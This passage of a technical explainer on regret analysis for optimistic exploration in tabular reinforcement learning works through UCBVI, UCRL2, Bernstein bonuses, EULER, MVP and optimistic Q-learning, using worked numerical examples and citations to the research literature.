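In the earlier two-step example, the agent with a bonus of 0.35 values climbing at 0.93. It climbs and earns 0.65 on average, so the right-hand side of the bound is 0.93 − 0.65 = 0.28. Its true regret is zero because climbing is the best action. The bound includes the agent's uncertainty even when the agent chooses correctly, and becomes small only once it has enough data.

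If the data are unrepresentative, V̄ can fall below V★ and the inequality fails. In the example, runs where this happens could add 100,000 to the expected regret if δ = 0.01. The previous section's choice of δ = 1/(HK) cuts this to 1 with only a modest increase in the bonus, which depends on δ only through a logarithm.

The example has 400 table entries, each with up to a million visits, and each estimate can err in two directions. If the agent gives all 800 million possible errors an equal share of δ, the logarithm in its bonus is 25.1 for δ = 0.01 and 36.6 for δ = 1/(HK). The bonus is proportional to the square root of the logarithm, so it grows by only 21%. *Tabular MDPs*, from the RL Theory lecture notes, divides δ unevenly instead. It allows an error after u visits with probability δ/(u(u + 1)). These probabilities sum to δ over all u, so the agent does not need to know in advance how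 long it will play.

### The overestimate is a sum of surpluses

As stated in the previous section, V̄₁(s₁) − V^π₁(s₁) equals the expected sum of the surpluses along the agent's path. The proof compares two equations for the same action.

1. In state s at step h, the agent takes the action a with the highest Q̄. By the definition of the surplus, V̄ₕ(s) equals rₕ(s, a), plus the true average of V̄ₕ₊₁ over next states, plus Eₕ(s, a).
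2. The true value of the agent's policy, V^πₕ(s), equals rₕ(s, a) plus the true average of V^πₕ₊₁.
3. Subtracting cancels the reward. The difference at step h is therefore Eₕ(s, a) plus the average difference at step h + 1.
4. Repeating this from step 1 to step H leaves only surpluses, because both values are zero after the last step.

The reward cancels because V̄ and V^π refer to the same action, which is Chen and colleagues' reason for replacing V★ before expanding the difference. V★ refers to the best policy's action, which may earn a different reward and lead to different states.

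Large errors in states that the agent does not reach add nothing to the sum, and visits reduce the surplus in the states it does reach. Each episode is therefore good or informative, like each pull of a bandit arm, a point also made in the CS 6789 lecture slides *Exploration in Tabular MDPs*. If the sum of surpluses is at most ε, the agent's policy is within ε of the best one. If the sum exceeds ε, the agent visits state-action pairs that it knows poorly. For example, with 10 steps and a sum above 1, the average surplus exceeds 0.1 in at least one step.

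The identity concerns the expected path, whereas visit counts record the path the agent actually took. By chance, the agent might often miss the states where its surpluses are large. But given everything that happened before, each difference between the expected and actual outcomes has a mean of zero, so the differences do not build up in one direction. Azuma's inequality, which extends Hoeffding's inequality to sequences of this kind, bounds their total. Both RL Theory and Neu and Pike-Burke obtain the bound H√(2KH ln(1/δ)), which is about 96,000 in the example when δ = 0.01 and does not depend on the number of states or actions. Simchowitz and Jamieson instead replace each visit count with its expected value and show that the two agree within a constant factor once the expected count is large enough.

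### Surpluses shrink as visits accumulate

When an agent learns a model, the surplus is the bonus plus the error in its estimated average of V̄ at the next step. The estimate is an average of n numbers between 0 and H. If V̄ were a fixed function, then by Hoeffding's inequality the estimate could be too low or too high by more than H√(ln(1/δ)/(2n)), each with probability at most δ. If the agent uses this amount as its bonus and the error is no larger, the surplus is at most twice the bonus. With ln(1/δ) = 25.1 and H = 10, the bonus is about 3.5 after 100 visits and 0.35 after 10,000.

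Hoeffding's inequality only covers functions chosen before the data arrive, but the agent computes V̄ from the same data as the transition probabilities. To see why this matters, suppose a state-action pair leads to each of 1,000 states with equal probability, and ten visits have led to ten different states. The function that equals 1 in those ten states and 0 everywhere else has an estimated average of 1 but a true average of 0.01. V̄ depends on the data less directly, but its errors can still be related to the errors in the estimated probabilities, because the states the agent reached from a pair are the ones it went on to learn about.

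A crude solution is to bound the error for every possible function at once. The error is largest for functions that take one of their two extreme values in every state, and there are 2^S of these. A union bound over all of them adds S · ln 2 to the logarithm, so the error grows from order H/√n to order H√(S/n). The proof in *Exploration in Tabular MDPs* uses this method and gives regret of order H²S√(AK), which is 2 million in the example instead of 632,000.

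Azar, Osband and Munos (2017), in *Minimax Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning*, avoid most of this cost by splitting V̄ into two parts:

V̄ = V★ + (V̄ − V★).

The agent does not know V★, but V★ is fixed by the problem and does not depend on the data. Hoeffding's inequality therefore bounds the error in its average without an extra factor of √S. The remaining error, in the average of V̄ − V★, is a small correction once the agent has data, because it is the product of the error in the probabilities and the error in the values, both of which shrink.

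To bound the correction, Azar and colleagues treat likely and unlikely next states differently:

- For a next state that the agent expects to have reached at least about H² times from this pair (up to a logarithm), the error in the estimated probability is at most 1/H of the probability itself. Together these states add at most 1/H of the average overestimate at the next step. Over the whole episode, this multiplies the bound by at most (1 + 1/H)^H, which is 2.6 for H = 10 and always below 2.72.
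- All the other next states together add an error of order SH²/n. The sum of 1/n over the visits to one entry grows only with the logarithm of the number of visits, so over all SAH entries this adds regret of order S²AH³, up to logarithms.

In the example, S²AH³ is 400,000, which is not small compared with the leading term of 632,000. But S²AH³ stays nearly constant while the leading term grows with √K, reaching 6.3 million after 100 million episodes. A later section covers how many episodes it generally takes for the leading term to become much larger than S²AH³, and how later algorithms reduced that number.

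### Adding up the visits

An entry that the agent visits N times contributes 1 + 1/√2 + 1/√3 + … + 1/√N, which is at most 2√N. For 100 visits, the sum is 18.6 and the bound is 20. The agent makes KH visits in total, spread over SAH entries. Because the square root grows more and more slowly, the total is largest when all entries receive the same number of visits. In the example, 10 million visits over 400 entries make 25,000 visits each, so the total is at most 400 × 2 × √25,000, or about 126,000. In general, the total is at most 2√(SAH · KH).

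On the first visit to an entry, n is zero, so H/√n is undefined. But the agent never estimates a value above H, so a first visit adds at most H to the regret. The 400 first visits in the example add at most 4,000 in total.

It matters that the sum runs over table entries, because one visit to an entry improves the estimate for every policy that uses it. Treating every policy as an arm of a slot machine and running the bandit algorithm on those arms fails because it learns about each policy separately. The CS 6789 lecture slides *Exploration in MAB and Tabular MDPs* give the number of policies as A^(SH), so this method has regret of order √(A^(SH) · K). With 10 states, 4 actions and 10 steps, there are 4^100 policies, a number with 61 digits.

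The rate leaves out constants and logarithms, which are large. The last column of this table includes them for δ = 0.01. It uses the Hoeffding bonus above, with a surplus of twice the bonus, but still omits the lower-order terms and the correction for dependent data.

| Episodes K | Largest possible total reward | √(H⁴SAK) | With constants and logarithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 100,000 | 63,000 | 810,000 |
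| 1 million | 10 million | 632,000 | 9 million |
| 100 million | 1 billion | 6.3 million | 98 million |

After 10,000 episodes the full bound is uninformative, because no agent can lose more than 100,000. After a million it is barely informative, and after 100 million it limits the loss to about a tenth of the largest possible reward. Published constants are even larger. In Azar and colleagues' bound for a version of this algorithm with time-homogeneous transitions, the leading term alone is about 113 million for the example with a million episodes, compared with a bare rate of 200,000. An actual agent may do far better than such a bound, because the proof uses worst-case assumptions at every step. The rate is useful for showing how regret grows with K and the size of the problem, but it does not predict the regret of a particular run.

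The rate is also not the best possible. It exceeds the benchmark for stage-dependent transitions, √(H³SAK), which is 200,000 in the example, by a factor of √H. The extra factor comes from the Hoeffding bonus, which allows the next state's value to vary over the whole range from 0 to H at every step. The next section describes sharper bonuses that use the actual variation.

### What goes wrong without a bonus

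An agent that plans with its estimated probabilities and adds no bonus still meets three of the four premises. The difference between its estimated value and the true value of its policy is a sum of surpluses along its path, those surpluses shrink with the number of visits, and the visits accumulate. The greedy agent therefore learns the value of its own policy. In the two-step example, the agent that gave up climbing correctly estimates the value of staying at 0.6. All the surpluses on its path are zero, yet it has a regret of 0.05 in every episode.

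The missing premise is optimism. Writing V̂ for the greedy agent's estimates, its regret in an episode has two parts:

V★₁(s₁) − V^π₁(s₁) = [V★₁(s₁) − V̂₁(s₁)] + [V̂₁(s₁) − V^π₁(s₁)].

The proof bounds the second bracket, which is zero in this example. The first bracket is the amount by which the agent underestimates the best policy. An expansion like the one above shows that it is at most the expected sum of underestimates along the best policy's path. Here that path starts with climbing, which the agent values at 0.58 instead of 0.65. This underestimate of 0.07 would shrink if the agent climbed more often, but it has stopped climbing. The counting argument does not help, because it applies only to visits on the path the agent takes, and the errors are on a different path. Azar and colleagues warn that planning with such estimates "may never learn the optimal policy".

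With optimistic estimates, the first bracket is zero or negative, so the proof can drop it. The remainder involves only the agent's own estimates and policy, and the agent has data about both. RL Theory stresses that this single step has "already eliminated the dependence on the (unknown) optimal policy". The slides *Exploration in Tabular MDPs* label the computed value in the new bound "This is something we can control!"

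The same step works for many ways of building the overestimate. Neu and Pike-Burke prove a single bound for a broad class of algorithms that are optimistic over a set of models. Whenever the true model stays in the set, the regret is at most the noise term of 96,000 from above plus two confidence terms for each step on the path played, one for errors in each direction. Analysing a new algorithm of this class only requires showing that its set contains the true model with high probability and then adding up its confidence terms.

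Replacing V★ with the optimistic value also lets the agent bound its own regret. Suppose that over 10,000 episodes the optimistic value of the starting state averaged 7.2 and the agent collected an average of 6.9. If the estimates were optimistic, the best policy earns at most 7.2 on average from the same starting states, so the agent's average regret was at most about 0.3, give or take sampling error. The agent can calculate this bound without knowing the best policy.

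## Building the overestimate from a learned model

The regret proof requires estimates that are at least Q★ and surpluses that shrink with experience. A model-based agent gets both by estimating the transition probabilities from its visits and then planning in an environment slightly better than the estimated one. Much of the progress between 2002 and 2020 came from reducing how much better that environment is while keeping the estimates at least Q★.

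R-max, which Ronen Brafman and Moshe Tennenholtz published in 2002, uses a crude margin. The agent assumes that a state-action pair leads to the highest possible reward until it has tried the pair a fixed number of times, and then uses its averages with no margin. This is the one-try agent of the previous section with a larger number of tries. In 2005 Alexander Strehl and Michael Littman replaced the threshold with confidence intervals that narrow at every visit, a method they called model-based interval estimation (MBIE). In a variant, MBIE-EB, the agent adds a fixed constant divided by √n to each estimate. Azar and colleagues describe their algorithm as a refinement of MBIE-EB. UCRL2, which Thomas Jaksch, Ronald Ortner and Peter Auer published in 2010, is the standard example of optimism over a set of models.

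### UCRL2's set of plausible models

For each state-action pair, the agent has an estimated probability P̂(s′ | s, a) for every next state. UCRL2 keeps all the probability vectors whose distance from this estimate is at most a radius β. The distance is the sum of the absolute differences over all next states. In the version that RL Theory analyses, the radius after n visits is

β = 2√((S ln 2 + ln(n(n+1)SA/δ)) / (2n)).

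With probability at least 1 − δ, the true probabilities stay inside this set throughout the run. The agent plays the best policy for the most favourable model in the set.

Once the agent has values for the next step, it can easily find the best model for one pair by moving a probability of β/2 from the next states with the lowest values to the one with the highest. Moving an amount x adds x to one entry of the probability vector and removes a total of x from others, so it uses 2x of the allowed distance.

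With time-homogeneous transitions, the agent should use the same model at every step, but a backward calculation cannot enforce that. RL Theory therefore lets the optimistic model differ from step to step. The regret proof still holds because it treats each step separately.

The radius contains the term S ln 2 because the bound covers the whole probability vector, using the union bound over 2^S functions from the previous section. An example shows that covering the whole vector does require a larger radius. Suppose a pair leads to each of 100 states with equal probability, values range from 0 to 10, and the agent has tried the pair 1,000 times. It has reached each state about ten times, give or take three, and the errors in the 100 estimated probabilities add up to about 0.25. A function that is 10 in the states the agent reached more than ten times and 0 in the others has an estimated average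 about 1.26 too high. For a function chosen before the data arrived, such as 10 in states 1 to 50 and 0 in the rest, the typical error is only about 0.13, which is smaller by a factor of 10, or √S.

Jaksch, Ortner and Auer studied an agent that acts forever without episodes. Their regret bound is of order DS√(AT), where T counts steps and the diameter D is the average time the agent needs to get between the two states that are hardest to connect. For episodes with stage-dependent transitions, the same approach gives the H²S√(AK) bound from the previous section, which is √(HS) times the optimal rate, or 10 times with 10 states and 10 steps per episode.

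### The UCBVI algorithm

UCBVI, short for upper confidence bound value iteration, is the 2017 algorithm of Azar and colleagues. It removes the factor √S by putting the margin on the values instead of the probabilities. UCBVI is the agent whose regret the previous section bounded. In the version for stage-dependent transitions that Chen and colleagues set out, its backward calculation is

Q̄ₕ(s, a) = min{H, rₕ(s, a) + P̂V̄ₕ₊₁ + bₕ(s, a)}.

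P̂V is the estimated average of a function V over the next states, PV is the true average, and b is the bonus. An entry with no visits gets the value H.

The original algorithm differs in two details. It pools the counts from all H steps, because it assumes time-homogeneous transitions. It also includes the previous episode's Q̄ in the minimum, so an estimate never rises from one episode to the next.

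The simplest bonus is the Hoeffding bonus of the previous section, H√(L/(2n)), where L is the logarithm that covers all entries and episodes. With H = 10 and L = 25, it falls below the cap of 10 after 13 visits. The 2017 paper uses a much larger bonus, 7HL/√n, with L outside the square root. For 10 states, 4 actions, 10 steps and a million episodes, L is 26 when δ = 0.01, and this bonus exceeds the cap until an entry has about 33,000 visits.

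### Why the bonus guarantees optimism

The proof works backwards through the episode, as the proof for strong optimism did. It assumes that for every entry and every episode, the error in the estimated average of V★ is no larger than the bonus:

|P̂V★ₕ₊₁ − PV★ₕ₊₁| ≤ bₕ(s, a).

After the last step, V̄ and V★ are both zero. Now suppose that V̄ₕ₊₁ is at least V★ₕ₊₁ in every state. If the cap sets Q̄ₕ(s, a) to H, it is at least Q★ₕ(s, a), because no true value exceeds H. Otherwise, subtract the Bellman equation for Q★ from the formula for Q̄. The rewards cancel, which leaves

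Q̄ₕ(s, a) − Q★ₕ(s, a) = bₕ(s, a) + P̂(V̄ₕ₊₁ − V★ₕ₊₁) + (P̂V★ₕ₊₁ − PV★ₕ₊₁).

The middle term is an average of nonnegative numbers, so it is nonnegative. The last term is at least −bₕ(s, a) by assumption. The sum is therefore at least zero, and V̄ₕ is at least V★ₕ in every state. The original algorithm also takes a minimum with the previous episode's estimate, which preserves the bound because that estimate was also at least Q★.

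The proof uses only the sign of V̄ − V★, which needs no confidence interval, so it doesn't depend on how accurate P̂V̄ is. The bonus therefore has to cover only the error at V★, which, as the previous section explained, adds no factor of √S. To set the bonus, the agent needs to know only that V★ lies between 0 and H.

In the two-step example, the agent's five climbs left its estimate 0.07 too low, so any bonus of at least 0.07 would have kept the estimate optimistic. The Hoeffding bonus for five visits with H = 2 and δ = 0.01 is 1.36, about 19 times as much. It is this large because it must also cover runs much unluckier than this one, which was only mildly unlucky.

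UCBVI uses a smaller bonus than UCRL2 but loses strong optimism as a result. When the cap does not apply, its surplus is the bonus plus the error at V★ plus the error at V̄ − V★. The bonus does not cover the last term, so a surplus can be negative even though every estimate is at least Q★.

### Hoeffding and Bernstein bonuses

The next state's value often varies far less than the Hoeffding bonus allows for. If an action leads to a state worth 6 with probability 0.9 and to one worth 5 otherwise, a few visits are enough to estimate the average value well.

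Bernstein's inequality takes this into account. It bounds the error by a term that depends on the variance, plus a term that shrinks faster. Since the agent does not know the variance, Azar and colleagues use a form with the variance in the data, which for a fixed function V between 0 and H gives the bound

√(2 · Var(V) · L / n) + 7HL/(3n),

where Var(V) is the variance of V over next states under P̂. The table compares the two bounds for H = 10 and L = 25. The low-variance column is the action just described, with a variance of 0.09. The high-variance column is an action that leads to a value of 0 or 10 with equal probability, which has the largest possible variance, 25.

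| Visits n | Hoeffding | Bernstein, variance 0.09 | Bernstein, variance 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.54 | 6.05 | 9.37 |
| 1,000 | 1.12 | 0.65 | 1.70 |
| 10,000 | 0.35 | 0.08 | 0.41 |
| 100,000 | 0.11 | 0.013 | 0.12 |

With little data, the Bernstein bound is looser than the other bound because its 1/n term is large. At 100,000 visits, it is about nine times smaller for the low-variance action and about 5% larger for the high-variance one. An environment could still have many high-variance actions, so it is not obvious that the Bernstein bound improves the worst case.

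### How total variance saves a factor of √H

It does improve the worst case, because an episode cannot have a high variance at every step. The reason is the law of total variance. Fix a policy and look at the total reward still to come from some state. Its variance has two parts. One is the variance of the next state's value, and the other is the average variance of what follows after that next state. The same split applies to what follows, and so on to the end of the episode. The result is an exact identity:

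The expected sum of the next-state variances along the path equals the variance of the episode's total reward.

The total reward lies between 0 and H, so its variance is at most H²/4, however many steps there are.

Two small environments with H = 10 illustrate this. In both, the starting state gives no reward and nine transitions follow. In the first environment, each transition leads with equal probability to a state with reward 1 or a state with reward 0, regardless of what came before. The next state's value has a variance of 0.25 at each transition, and the nine variances sum to 2.25, which is the variance of the total reward. In the second, a fair coin toss at the first transition decides whether the nine remaining steps all give reward 1 or all give reward 0. The next state's value at that transition is 9 or 0, with a variance of 20.25. Nothing after it is random, so the sum is 20.25,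 again the variance of the total reward. A Hoeffding bonus allows for a variance of 25 at each of the nine transitions, or 225 in total, although the true sum can never exceed 25.

Suppose every entry has 10,000 visits. The nine Hoeffding bonuses on a path then add up to 3.18, and the leading Bernstein terms add up to 0.32 in both environments. In the least favourable case, a variance of 25 spread evenly over the nine transitions, the Bernstein terms add up to 1.06. This is smaller than the Hoeffding total by a factor of 3, the square root of the number of transitions.

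The regret bound follows by combining this with the visit counts. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality separates the variances from the counts:

Σ √(Var/n) ≤ √(Σ Var) · √(Σ 1/n),

where the sums run over all steps of all K episodes. The sum of the variances is of order KH² at most, by the identity. Chen and colleagues show that the sum of 1/n is at most 2SAH log₂ K. Apart from logarithms, the product is √(H³SAK), the optimal rate. If every variance could be of order H², the first sum would be KH³ and the product √(H⁴SAK), which is the Hoeffding rate.

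The identity applies to the variance under the true transition probabilities and the true value of the agent's policy, but the agent computes its bonus from P̂ and V̄. Azar and colleagues bound the difference between the two variances and show that it adds only lower-order terms to the regret.

### When a variance bonus breaks the induction

The variance bonus must cover the error at V★, but the agent can compute only the variance of V̄. Although V̄ is at least V★ in every state, either one can have the larger variance.

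With a Bernstein bonus, a higher value estimate at the next step can produce a lower estimate at the current one. Suppose an agent has tried an action 100 times, reaching a good state worth 4 on 90 visits and a bad state worth 0 on the other ten. With L = 25 and only the leading Bernstein term, the estimate based on these true values is 3.6 plus a bonus of 0.85, or 4.45. If the agent instead overestimates the bad state at 2, the average rises to 3.8, but the two states' values are closer together, so the bonus falls to 0.42 and the total is 4.22.

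The estimate here still exceeds the true value, which is at most 4. But the induction no longer works, because it requires that raising V̄ never lowers Q̄. With three or more next states, the estimate can fall slightly below the true value.

Azar and colleagues repair the proof by adding a correction to the bonus:

b = √(8L · Var(V̄ₕ₊₁)/n) + 14HL/(3n) + √((8/n) · Σ P̂(s′ | s, a) · min(10,000 · H³S²AL²/N′(s′), H²)).

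N′(s′) is the number of times the agent has been in s′ at step h + 1, and the sum runs over next states. The last square root is the correction for the possible difference between V̄ and V★ at the next step, which shrinks as the agent visits s′ more often.

The proof of optimism uses a regret bound to show that the correction is large enough. If the estimates have been optimistic so far, the overestimates on all past visits to s′ add up to at most a constant times √N′(s′). Because the estimates never rise, the latest overestimate is at most the average of the past ones, which is at most of order 1/√N′(s′). This bounds the difference in variance, so the new estimate is also optimistic, and the induction continues.

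The correction does not affect the leading term of the regret, but it is very large in practice. In the example with 10 states, 4 actions and 10 steps, it stays at its maximum until the agent has visited s′ about 27 billion times at that step. This takes at least as many episodes, because the agent can visit a state at a given step only once per episode. Until then, the bonus shrinks no faster than a constant times H/√n, like the Hoeffding bonus.

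### EULER: estimating the value from both sides

Zanette and Brunskill (2019), in *Tighter Problem-Dependent Regret Bounds in Reinforcement Learning without Domain Knowledge*, measure the uncertainty about V★ instead of bounding it in advance. Their algorithm, EULER, computes a lower estimate V̲ as well as the optimistic V̄. It computes V̲ with the same backward recursion, using the action the agent will take, but subtracts the bonus. With high probability, V★ lies between V̲ and V̄.

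Standard deviations obey a triangle inequality, so the standard deviation of V★ is at most that of V̄ plus that of V̄ − V★. The latter is no more than the root mean square of V̄ − V̲, which the agent can compute. EULER's bonus therefore consists of

√(2L · Var(V̄ₕ₊₁)/n) + √(2L/n) · √(P̂(V̄ₕ₊₁ − V̲ₕ₊₁)²),

plus terms of order HL/n. In the example with the good and bad states, the standard deviation of V̄ is 0.6, but that of V★ is 1.2. If the lower estimate is 4 for the good state and 0 for the bad one, the root mean square of the difference is 0.63. The sum of 1.23 is just enough.

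This bonus adapts to the environment. Zanette and Brunskill define ℚ★ as the largest variance, over all entries, of the immediate reward plus the next state's optimal value. For time-homogeneous transitions, the leading term of EULER's regret is of order √(ℚ★SAT), where T = KH. Converting to stage-dependent transitions gives √(ℚ★H²SAK). They also prove a bound that depends on 𝒢, the largest total reward possible in an episode, and the same conversion gives √(𝒢²HSAK). EULER does not need to know ℚ★ or 𝒢, and the smaller bound applies.

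In a deterministic environment, ℚ★ is zero and the leading term disappears, as expected when one try per entry is enough. If only one goal pays a reward of 1 per episode, 𝒢 is 1 and the leading term is smaller than the worst-case rate by a factor of H. In the running example, it is 20,000 instead of 200,000. ℚ★ is also small when the next state barely depends on the current state and action. If it does not depend on them at all, two states differ in value by at most 1, the largest immediate reward, so the variance of the next value is at most 0.25. The leading term in the example is then about 32,000.

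### MVP: a bonus that cannot fall too fast

Both corrections make up for a difference between V̄ and V★. Zhang, Ji and Du (2020), in *Is Reinforcement Learning More Difficult Than Bandits?*, removed the need for one. Their algorithm, Monotonic Value Propagation (MVP), treats Q̄ₕ as a function of the next step's values, and its bonus has two properties:

- If the agent could insert V★ at the next step, the result would be at least Q★.
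- Raising the next step's values never lowers the result.

Together these restore the induction. If V̄ₕ₊₁ ≥ V★ₕ₊₁, then inserting V̄ₕ₊₁ gives at least as much as inserting V★ₕ₊₁, which gives at least Q★ₕ.

The variance term violates the second property when the standard deviation is small. Raising the value of a bad next state that has probability p raises the average by p times the increase. It also reduces the standard deviation, and the reduction is steepest, relative to p, when the standard deviation is small compared with how far the bad state's value lies below the average. MVP's proof therefore uses an estimate of the form

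P̂V + max{c · √(Var(V) · L/n), d · HL/n}.

When the standard deviation is small, the second expression in the braces is larger. It does not depend on V, so the estimate rises with the average. When the standard deviation is large enough that the variance term is larger, raising one value by a small amount reduces the bonus by at most c²/d times what it adds to the average. The estimate therefore never falls when a value rises, if d is at least c². MVP's proof uses c = 20/3 and d = c² = 400/9.

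In the example with the good and bad states, take c = √2 and d = 2. The term d · HL/n is then 5, which is larger than the variance term whichever value the agent gives the bad state. The estimate is 8.6 if that value is 0 and 8.8 if it is 2, so the estimate now increases with the value, as it should. The drawback is that the estimate is larger while data are scarce.

The bonus in the algorithm adds the terms instead of taking the larger one, which is simpler and at least as big. Zhang and colleagues scale rewards so that an episode pays at most 1 in total, and their bonus is

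(460/9) · √(Var(V̄ₕ₊₁) · L/n) + 2√2 · √(r̂L/n) + (544/9) · L/n,

where r̂ is the average observed reward. The middle term covers unknown rewards. With L = 25, the last term alone keeps estimates at their maximum for about 1,500 visits, which is long but a far cry from 27 billion. Since the bonus no longer depends on how close V̄ is to V★, the lower-order part of the regret also has a much weaker dependence on H, which a later section takes up.

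Chen and colleagues use the same form in their account of UCBVI, with a variance term, a 1/n term and no correction.

### Sets of models and bonuses as one calculation

UCRL2 seems to work quite differently from UCBVI, since one searches over models and the other adds a number to a value. But the search at a single state-action pair is also an addition:

the highest PV̄ over all P in the set = P̂V̄ + the highest (P − P̂)V̄ over all P in the set.

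The last term is a bonus. When the set contains all vectors within distance β, moving a probability of β/2 raises the average by at most β/2 times the difference between the highest and lowest values. The bonus of 0.35 in the earlier discussion of optimism over models is the case β = 1, since the next-step values differ by 0.7.

The bonus depends on the distance used to define the set. If the set contains every vector P for which the sum of (P − P̂)²/P̂ over next states is at most ε, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality bounds the bonus by √(ε · Var(V̄)). A radius ε of order L/n then gives the leading term of a Bernstein bonus.

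Neu and Pike-Burke's equivalence result extends this to whole episodes. They write optimistic planning as a single maximisation over policies and plausible models. This problem has a dual, a second optimisation problem with the same optimal value, whose unknowns are the values V̄. Solving the dual amounts to running the backward recursion with a bonus. An algorithm can therefore keep the simple proof of a model-optimistic method's regret bound while using as little computation as UCBVI.

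The difference in regret remains despite the equivalence. A bonus from a set must cover the error at V̄, whatever V̄ turns out to be, so it must account for error in the full probability vector, whereas UCBVI's bonus covers only the error at V★. Some bonuses also do not come from any set. If the bonus for climbing were 0.76, the agent would estimate the value of climbing at 1.34, but no success probability can make climbing worth more than 1.

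### Planning one step at a time

UCBVI solves an entire decision problem before each episode, which takes on the order of S · A · 𝒩 · H multiplications, where 𝒩 is the largest number of next states any action can lead to. *Tight Regret Bounds for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Greedy Policies* (Efroni, Merlis and colleagues, 2019) shows that the agent can skip almost all of this work.

The agent starts with V̄ₕ(s) = H − h + 1 everywhere. When it reaches a state, it computes Q̄ for the actions in that state only, using the bonus and the next step's values from the previous episode. It takes the action with the largest Q̄ and lowers V̄ for that state to this Q̄ if it is smaller than the old value. All other states keep their old values. Computation per episode falls by a factor of S, to A · 𝒩 · H.

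The old values may be out of date. In a chain of 20 steps, a discovery at the last step can take 19 more episodes to reach the first, because each episode carries it back by at most one step. Values only ever fall, so an out-of-date value is too high rather than too low, and the agent remains optimistic. The delay also adds little regret. If the starting state's value is far above what the policy earns, then either the model is still inaccurate or the values along the path will drop considerably during the episode. Each of the SH values starts at H or less and cannot fall below zero, so the drops total at most SH², which is 1,000 with 10 states and 10 steps. If the agent knows the model exactly and only has to plan, its total expected regret is therefore at most SH², however many episodes it plays.

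Efroni and colleagues apply the method to UCRL2 and EULER and prove that the regret of each stays the same up to constant and logarithmic factors.

Another way to save computation, which Azar and colleagues mention and MVP uses, is to replan only when the visit count of some pair has doubled. In the example with time-homogeneous transitions, this happens fewer than 1,000 times in a million episodes, so in such a long run it saves more than one-step planning. One-step planning saves more when there are so many states that some pair's count doubles in almost every episode.

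Neither method reduces the memory an agent needs. The agent still stores how often each entry led to each next state, which takes up to S²AH counts if transitions are stage-dependent. For 10 states, 4 actions and 10 steps, that is 4,000 counts, while the table of Q-values has 400 entries. With 1,000 states, the model is 1,000 times as large as the table.

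## Building the overestimate without a model

A UCBVI agent stores estimated transition probabilities and plans with them before every episode, whereas a Q-learning agent only keeps a table of Q-values and, after each action, moves one entry towards what it has just observed. In 2006 Alexander Strehl and colleagues gave the first guarantee for a method of this kind, delayed Q-learning, in which the agent updates an entry only after many visits, using the average of what it observed on the latest ones. That guarantee translates into regret that grows as K^(4/5). Jin and colleagues showed in 2018 that Q-learning with a bonus achieves the √K rate.

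### One entry per step

Every entry of Q̄ starts at H. At step h the agent takes the action with the highest Q̄ and observes the next state s′. If this is the t-th visit to the entry, the agent then sets

Q̄ₕ(s, a) ← (1 − αₜ) · Q̄ₕ(s, a) + αₜ · [rₕ(s, a) + V̄ₕ₊₁(s′) + bₜ],

where V̄ is the highest Q̄ in a state, capped at H. The expression in square brackets is the target. The learning rate αₜ = (H + 1)/(H + t) determines how far the entry moves towards it. In the simpler of the two versions, the bonus is bₜ = c√(H³L/t), where c is a constant and L is a logarithm.

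The agent uses V̄ₕ₊₁(s′), the estimated value of the next state it observes, instead of computing an average over all possible next states. Because s′ is drawn from the true transition probabilities, V̄ₕ₊₁(s′) is an unbiased estimate of that average, and the noise evens out over many visits.

Working without a model saves a lot of memory and computation when there are many states. With 1,000 states, 4 actions and 10 steps, the Q-learning agent stores 40,000 Q-values and as many visit counts, while UCBVI may need 40 million transition counts. Planning for one episode takes UCBVI up to 40 million multiplications, while the Q-learning agent makes ten updates and compares four actions in each.

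Since the first learning rate is 1, the starting value H serves only to make untried actions attractive, and the bonus keeps the estimates high after that. In *Optimistic Exploration Even with a Pessimistic Initialisation*, Rashid, Peng and colleagues (2020) instead start all entries at zero. Their agent adds C/(n + 1)^M to an entry with n visits whenever it chooses an action or computes a target. With C = H and M at least 1, the regret bound has the same rate as the original. They also show that on simple problems the regret can grow linearly with K if the agent leaves out the added term when choosing actions, or leaves the bonus out of its updates.

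### Why a plain average fails

A learning rate of 1/t would make each entry the plain average of all its targets, but early targets are less accurate because they contain the V̄ of early episodes, when the next state's value was still a large overestimate.

To see how much each target counts, unroll the update. After t visits, the entry is a weighted average of its t targets, and the i-th target has the weight

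wᵢ = αᵢ · (1 − αᵢ₊₁) · (1 − αᵢ₊₂) · … · (1 − αₜ).

The first factor is the weight it gets on arrival, and each later update shrinks it. For H = 10 and t = 20, the weights are:

| Visit | Weight with (H + 1)/(H + t) | Weight with 1/t |
|---|---|---|
| 20 (the latest) | 36.7% | 5% |
| 19 | 24.0% | 5% |
| 18 | 15.4% | 5% |
| 17 | 9.7% | 5% |
| 16 | 6.0% | 5% |
| 11 to 15 together | 7.9% | 25% |
| 1 to 10 together | 0.3% | 50% |

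The consequences are visible in a corridor of 10 steps with one action at each step, no randomness and no reward. All true values are zero and the agent needs no bonus, because there is nothing random to estimate, but its estimates still start at 10. The estimate for step 10 drops to zero at the first visit. The first target for step 9 was the starting value of step 10, so with a plain average the estimate for step 9 is 10/t after t episodes. The estimate for step 8 averages those overestimates and falls more slowly, and each earlier step is slower still. The estimate for step 1 is still about 8 after 1,000 episodes and above 5 after 8,000. With the learning rate of Jin and colleagues, the estimate for step 1 is 1.4 after 20 episodes and 0.2 after 30.

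Suppose the agent could instead take a route it knew to be worth 5. With the plain average, it would keep entering the corridor for more than 8,000 episodes and lose over 40,000 in total. With the other rate, it would leave after 15 episodes and lose 75. Each extra step in the corridor multiplies the delay under the plain average by about 2.7, so the delay grows exponentially with H.

Jin and colleagues' proof tracks the same effect by adding up what one overestimate at step h + 1 contributes to all later estimates at step h. With a plain average, the error from the i-th visit has weight 1/i, then 1/(i + 1), and so on, and the sum of these weights grows without limit. For the first visit, it reaches 9.8 after 10,000 visits. With the rate (H + 1)/(H + t), the sum is at most 1 + 1/H however long the agent plays. Over H steps, errors therefore grow by a factor of at most (1 + 1/H)^H, the same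 constant factor as in the proof for UCBVI.

Because the estimate gives almost no weight to older targets, it fluctuates more than an average over all visits would. With H = 10 and many visits, it is about as noisy as a plain average of 17% of the targets. The bonus is therefore of order √(H³/t), rather than the √(H²/t) of UCBVI's simplest version.

Neustroev and de Weerdt prove a regret bound for any learning rate that starts at 1, keeps the noise bounded and limits the total weight each error carries in later estimates. They try a slower decay, with t^ω in place of t for some ω between 1/2 and 1, because a power of about 0.8 had done best in earlier work on discounted problems (where later rewards count for less). Their regret bound then grows at least as fast as K^(1 − ω/2), which is K^0.6 for ω = 0.8, so it reaches the √K rate only at ω = 1.

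### Why the estimates stay optimistic

The proof is again an induction from the last step backwards. An entry with no visits has the value H, which is at least Q★. For an entry with t visits, subtracting the Bellman equation from the unrolled update gives

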